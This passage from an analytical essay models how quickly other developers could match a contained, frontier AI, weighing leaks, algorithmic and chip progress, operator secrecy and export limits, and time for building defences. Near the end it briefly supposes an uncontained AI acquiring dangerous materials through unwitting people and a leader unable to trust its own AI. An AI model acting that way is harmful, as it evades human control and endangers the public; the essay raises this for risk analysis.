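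Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that progress shared by all developers had made training 7.5 times more efficient, or about three and a half times a year. The yearly figure is an average over uneven progress, since nearly all of the gain had appeared by the middle of the period.

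Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The interval is wide partly because the data are poor. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives a 244-million-fold improvement over a year.

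Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The contained AI's contribution is harder to estimate. The nearest evidence is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, from which Cotra inferred that its algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. The lower figure corresponds to $x = a$, as in the illustration. Using the newest hardware rate and keeping $x = a$, the follower's wait in years becomes:

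| Ordinary algorithms, per year | No leak | 0.1 after 1 year | 0.5 after 1 year | All after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times better | 4.22 | 4.03 | 3.44 | 2.68 |
| 10 times better | 1.70 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| 50 times better | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.68 |

Using Epoch AI's best guess, the follower waits about 20 months without a leak. If half of the extra progress leaks after a year, the wait is only two and a half months shorter. When ordinary progress is very fast, leakage after a one-year lag makes almost no difference.

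The fastest rates probably don't apply to a contained AI, though. Epoch AI attributes them partly to distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers find ways to reach a given level with less computation, when another model may already have reached it. If the only AI at that level is contained, nobody outside can train on its answers, so followers would probably catch up more slowly.

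The value of $x$ may also be too high. In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same one-off gain from training on reasoning. If so, AI has added little extra progress at Anthropic, and there was less to leak. METR did attribute most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so $x$ could grow instead of staying constant.

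There is little direct evidence on $s$. Mertens and colleagues looked at the smallest models from major developers that could reach a modest test score. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to making those models smaller, which loosely suggests a share of one half. But the researchers did not trace methods from one company to another, and shared progress includes methods that companies published on purpose. A company trying to contain its results could presumably leak less.

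### Adding chips and smaller developers

The contained AI may also design better chips. Let $y$ be the log rate of the extra hardware progress, $r$ the share that reaches the follower and $M$ its lag. A small developer may also get less out of each new algorithm, so let $g$ be the fraction of the algorithmic log rate that it receives. Then

$$T = \frac{\ln(C_0/B) + g\,s\,x\,L + r\,y\,M}{h + g\,(a + s\,x) + r\,y},$$

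as long as $T$ is greater than both lags.

Suppose the AI's designs improve performance per dollar by a further factor of 1.4 a year, and the operator sells the chips to everyone but keeps all the algorithms secret. If it takes two years to turn a design into a delivered chip, the follower in the original illustration waits 3.0 years instead of 3.2. If it takes six months, the follower waits 2.7 years. The ability to manufacture such chips makes no difference here, because the follower can afford the AI more than a decade before it could learn to make them.

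The estimate includes $g$ because Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that much of the measured progress may then depend on developers buying more computing power, so a follower with a constant budget would progress more slowly than the published rate.

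The values of $g$ in the next table are invented, and the other inputs come from the original illustration, without the extra chips.

| Follower's budget | $g$ | Years with full gains, no leak | Years with reduced gains, no leak | Years with reduced gains, half leaks after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| $10 million | 0.75 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| $1 million | 0.5 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

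If gains do depend on scale, the richest followers still arrive at about the same time, but the small ones take years longer, which would leave fewer developers to watch in the meantime. Epoch AI isn't convinced that scale explains most of the progress, because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better training data may explain more of it, and a small developer might benefit from that just as much.

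### Which assumption matters most

Starting from the illustration in which half of the extra progress leaks after a year, and changing one input at a time, gives these results:

| Input | Range tried | Years until the follower can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's budget | $1 million to $100 million | 3.8 to 1.4 |
| Ordinary algorithms | 2 to 50 times better a year | 3.3 to 1.1 |
| Share that leaks | None to all | 3.2 to 2.3 |
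| Contained AI's extra factor | None to 9 times a year | 3.2 to 2.3 |
| Leak lag | 2 years to 3 months | 2.9 to 2.4 |
| Hardware | 1.36 to 1.66 times better a year | 2.6 to 2.4 |

The estimate depends most on the follower's budget and the pace of ordinary algorithmic progress. The pace of progress is the more serious uncertainty because its range is Epoch AI's 80% interval, whereas the budget range is arbitrary. The share that leaks and the contained AI's extra factor give identical results because the estimate depends only on their product. Leaking half of a large stream of discoveries therefore helps followers as much as leaking all of a stream half the size, with size measured on a log scale.

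The follower's skill can matter as much as its money. Mertens and colleagues estimated that some developers get up to 61 times as much from the same amount of computing as a typical small developer. If nothing leaked, a follower that needs ten times as much computation as the leader to get the same result would wait an extra 1.6 years.

The illustration also keeps the follower's budget constant, so it probably overestimates the delay. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. A follower that only doubled its budget every year would arrive after 2.2 years, even without a leak.

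Followers may also have their own AIs doing research. If these doubled the log rate of ordinary algorithmic progress, the follower would need only 1.8 years, again with no leak, which is slightly less than in the illustration where everything leaks within three months. So even if an operator kept every secret, the date could still come sooner because uncontained AIs elsewhere were doing similar research.

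### What the operator's choices buy

An operator can influence some of these inputs, though each choice has a drawback. The starting point is again the example with a wait of 2.6 years. How much each choice would change an input is a guess.

| Choice | Change | Years until the follower can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold results about AI | Share that leaks falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 3.05 |
| Release products without methods | Share falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 2.9 |
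| Delay publication | Lag rises from 1 year to 3 | 3.15 |
| Keep better chips from the follower | Its hardware stops improving | 3.1 |
| All of these | Share 0.1, lag 3 years, no better chips | 4.1 |

Withholding results about AI delays other developers by between five and six months. The operator would still release medicines and proofs, but would lose income from selling better training methods, and other developers, without those methods, would keep paying more for computing. Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other researchers might have helped to interpret it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. Showing such material confidentially to a regulator would preserve some scrutiny, though every additional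 reader increases the risk of a leak.

The operator would have to withhold datasets as well as algorithms. If Epoch AI is right that much of "algorithmic" progress comes from better data, publishing a large, carefully prepared dataset could help followers as much as publishing a new training method.

The operator loses less if it sells a product without explaining it, because it still gets paid. Buyers bear more of the burden, because they can't check the method, repair it or build on it. Scientists objected to AlphaFold 3's release for similar reasons. Withholding the explanation also doesn't stop a follower from buying a better chip and using it to train an AI.

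With half of the extra progress leaking, each additional year of delay postpones the follower's date by only about three months but makes honest users wait the full year. The effect is small because ordinary progress continues during the delay and the operator holds back only part of the total. In this illustration, a delay of more than 3.2 years would make the leak irrelevant, but few companies would keep a profitable discovery unpublished that long unless they could use it privately.

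Keeping better chips from the follower delays it by about six months, or by a year if no algorithms leak. Acting alone, the operator can withhold only the chips it designs. Stopping all of the follower's hardware progress would require action by governments and the other chipmakers. Sellers would lose customers, harmless users would lose access, and a large country would have more reason to build its own chip industry.

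A limit on the number of chips can work better than a higher price, because money can't get around it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% as much AI computing capacity as the world's largest. If a follower could use only 7% as much computation as the leader, its algorithms would have to become 14 times more efficient to match the leader's current level. That would take 2.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 14 months if it increased tenfold every year. Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than that, but they aren't limited to one data centre.

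The limit also gets harder to enforce. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,700 of the same chips in three years. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify their customers and watch for suspicious activity. These companies can cut off a customer quickly, as Amazon did with the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but they have no such control over a follower that owns its chips.

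### Using the extra time for defence

Together, the choices postpone the date by about a year and a half. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. The strongest case for a contained AI is that it could help build defences during Toner's "adaptation buffer", before anyone else reaches the same capability.

The leader would have a large advantage if it kept spending $1 billion on each training run and used all of the contained AI's methods immediately. When the follower reached the original capability after 2.6 years, the leader's newest run would be worth about 720 times as much computation as the follower's. A factor of 100 comes from the difference in budgets, and the rest from methods that haven't leaked. Even if both AIs were near a performance ceiling, the leader could run many more copies of its own to find software flaws, screen suspicious orders at laboratories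 or check reports from data centres.

But an AI can speed up only some of the work. A defence might normally take two years to design and two years to install. If the contained AI cuts the design stage to six months, hospitals and power companies still need two years to install the defence. It is ready after 2.5 years, just before a follower that arrives after 2.6. With Epoch AI's best guess for algorithms, the follower arrives after 1.5 years, or 1.7 if nothing leaks, so the defence is late either way. The operator would have to start work on it before its own AI reached the dangerous level, or choose defences that people can install quickly.

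Defences are also outputs, and as the Firefox fixes showed, they can help attackers before they protect users. An operator that publishes a defence may have to keep part of it secret until most people have installed it, which adds to the installation time.

Pilz and colleagues warned that a stronger AI may also not be enough in biology. Some defences would need access to sensitive networks or private messages, and people may reasonably refuse it. If the danger is that advanced AIs are hard to control, the leader may not be able to trust its own AI to build the defences. A leader that slows down to make its AI safer would also lose some of its advantage.

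The risk also grows with the number of followers. Suppose each developer that reaches the capability has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that the defences fail to stop. With 100 independent developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 87%. These figures are invented, but they show why a defence that is good enough against the first follower may be inadequate a few years later, when far more people can afford the same AI.

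This favours defences that don't depend on how many dangerous AIs exist. Pilz and colleagues mention screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which could stop an attacker who has the knowledge but still needs the materials. A contained AI could help design the screening, and companies could start using it before followers catch up. Screening would be much less useful against an attack made entirely in software, or against an uncontained AI that could get materials through people who didn't know their purpose.
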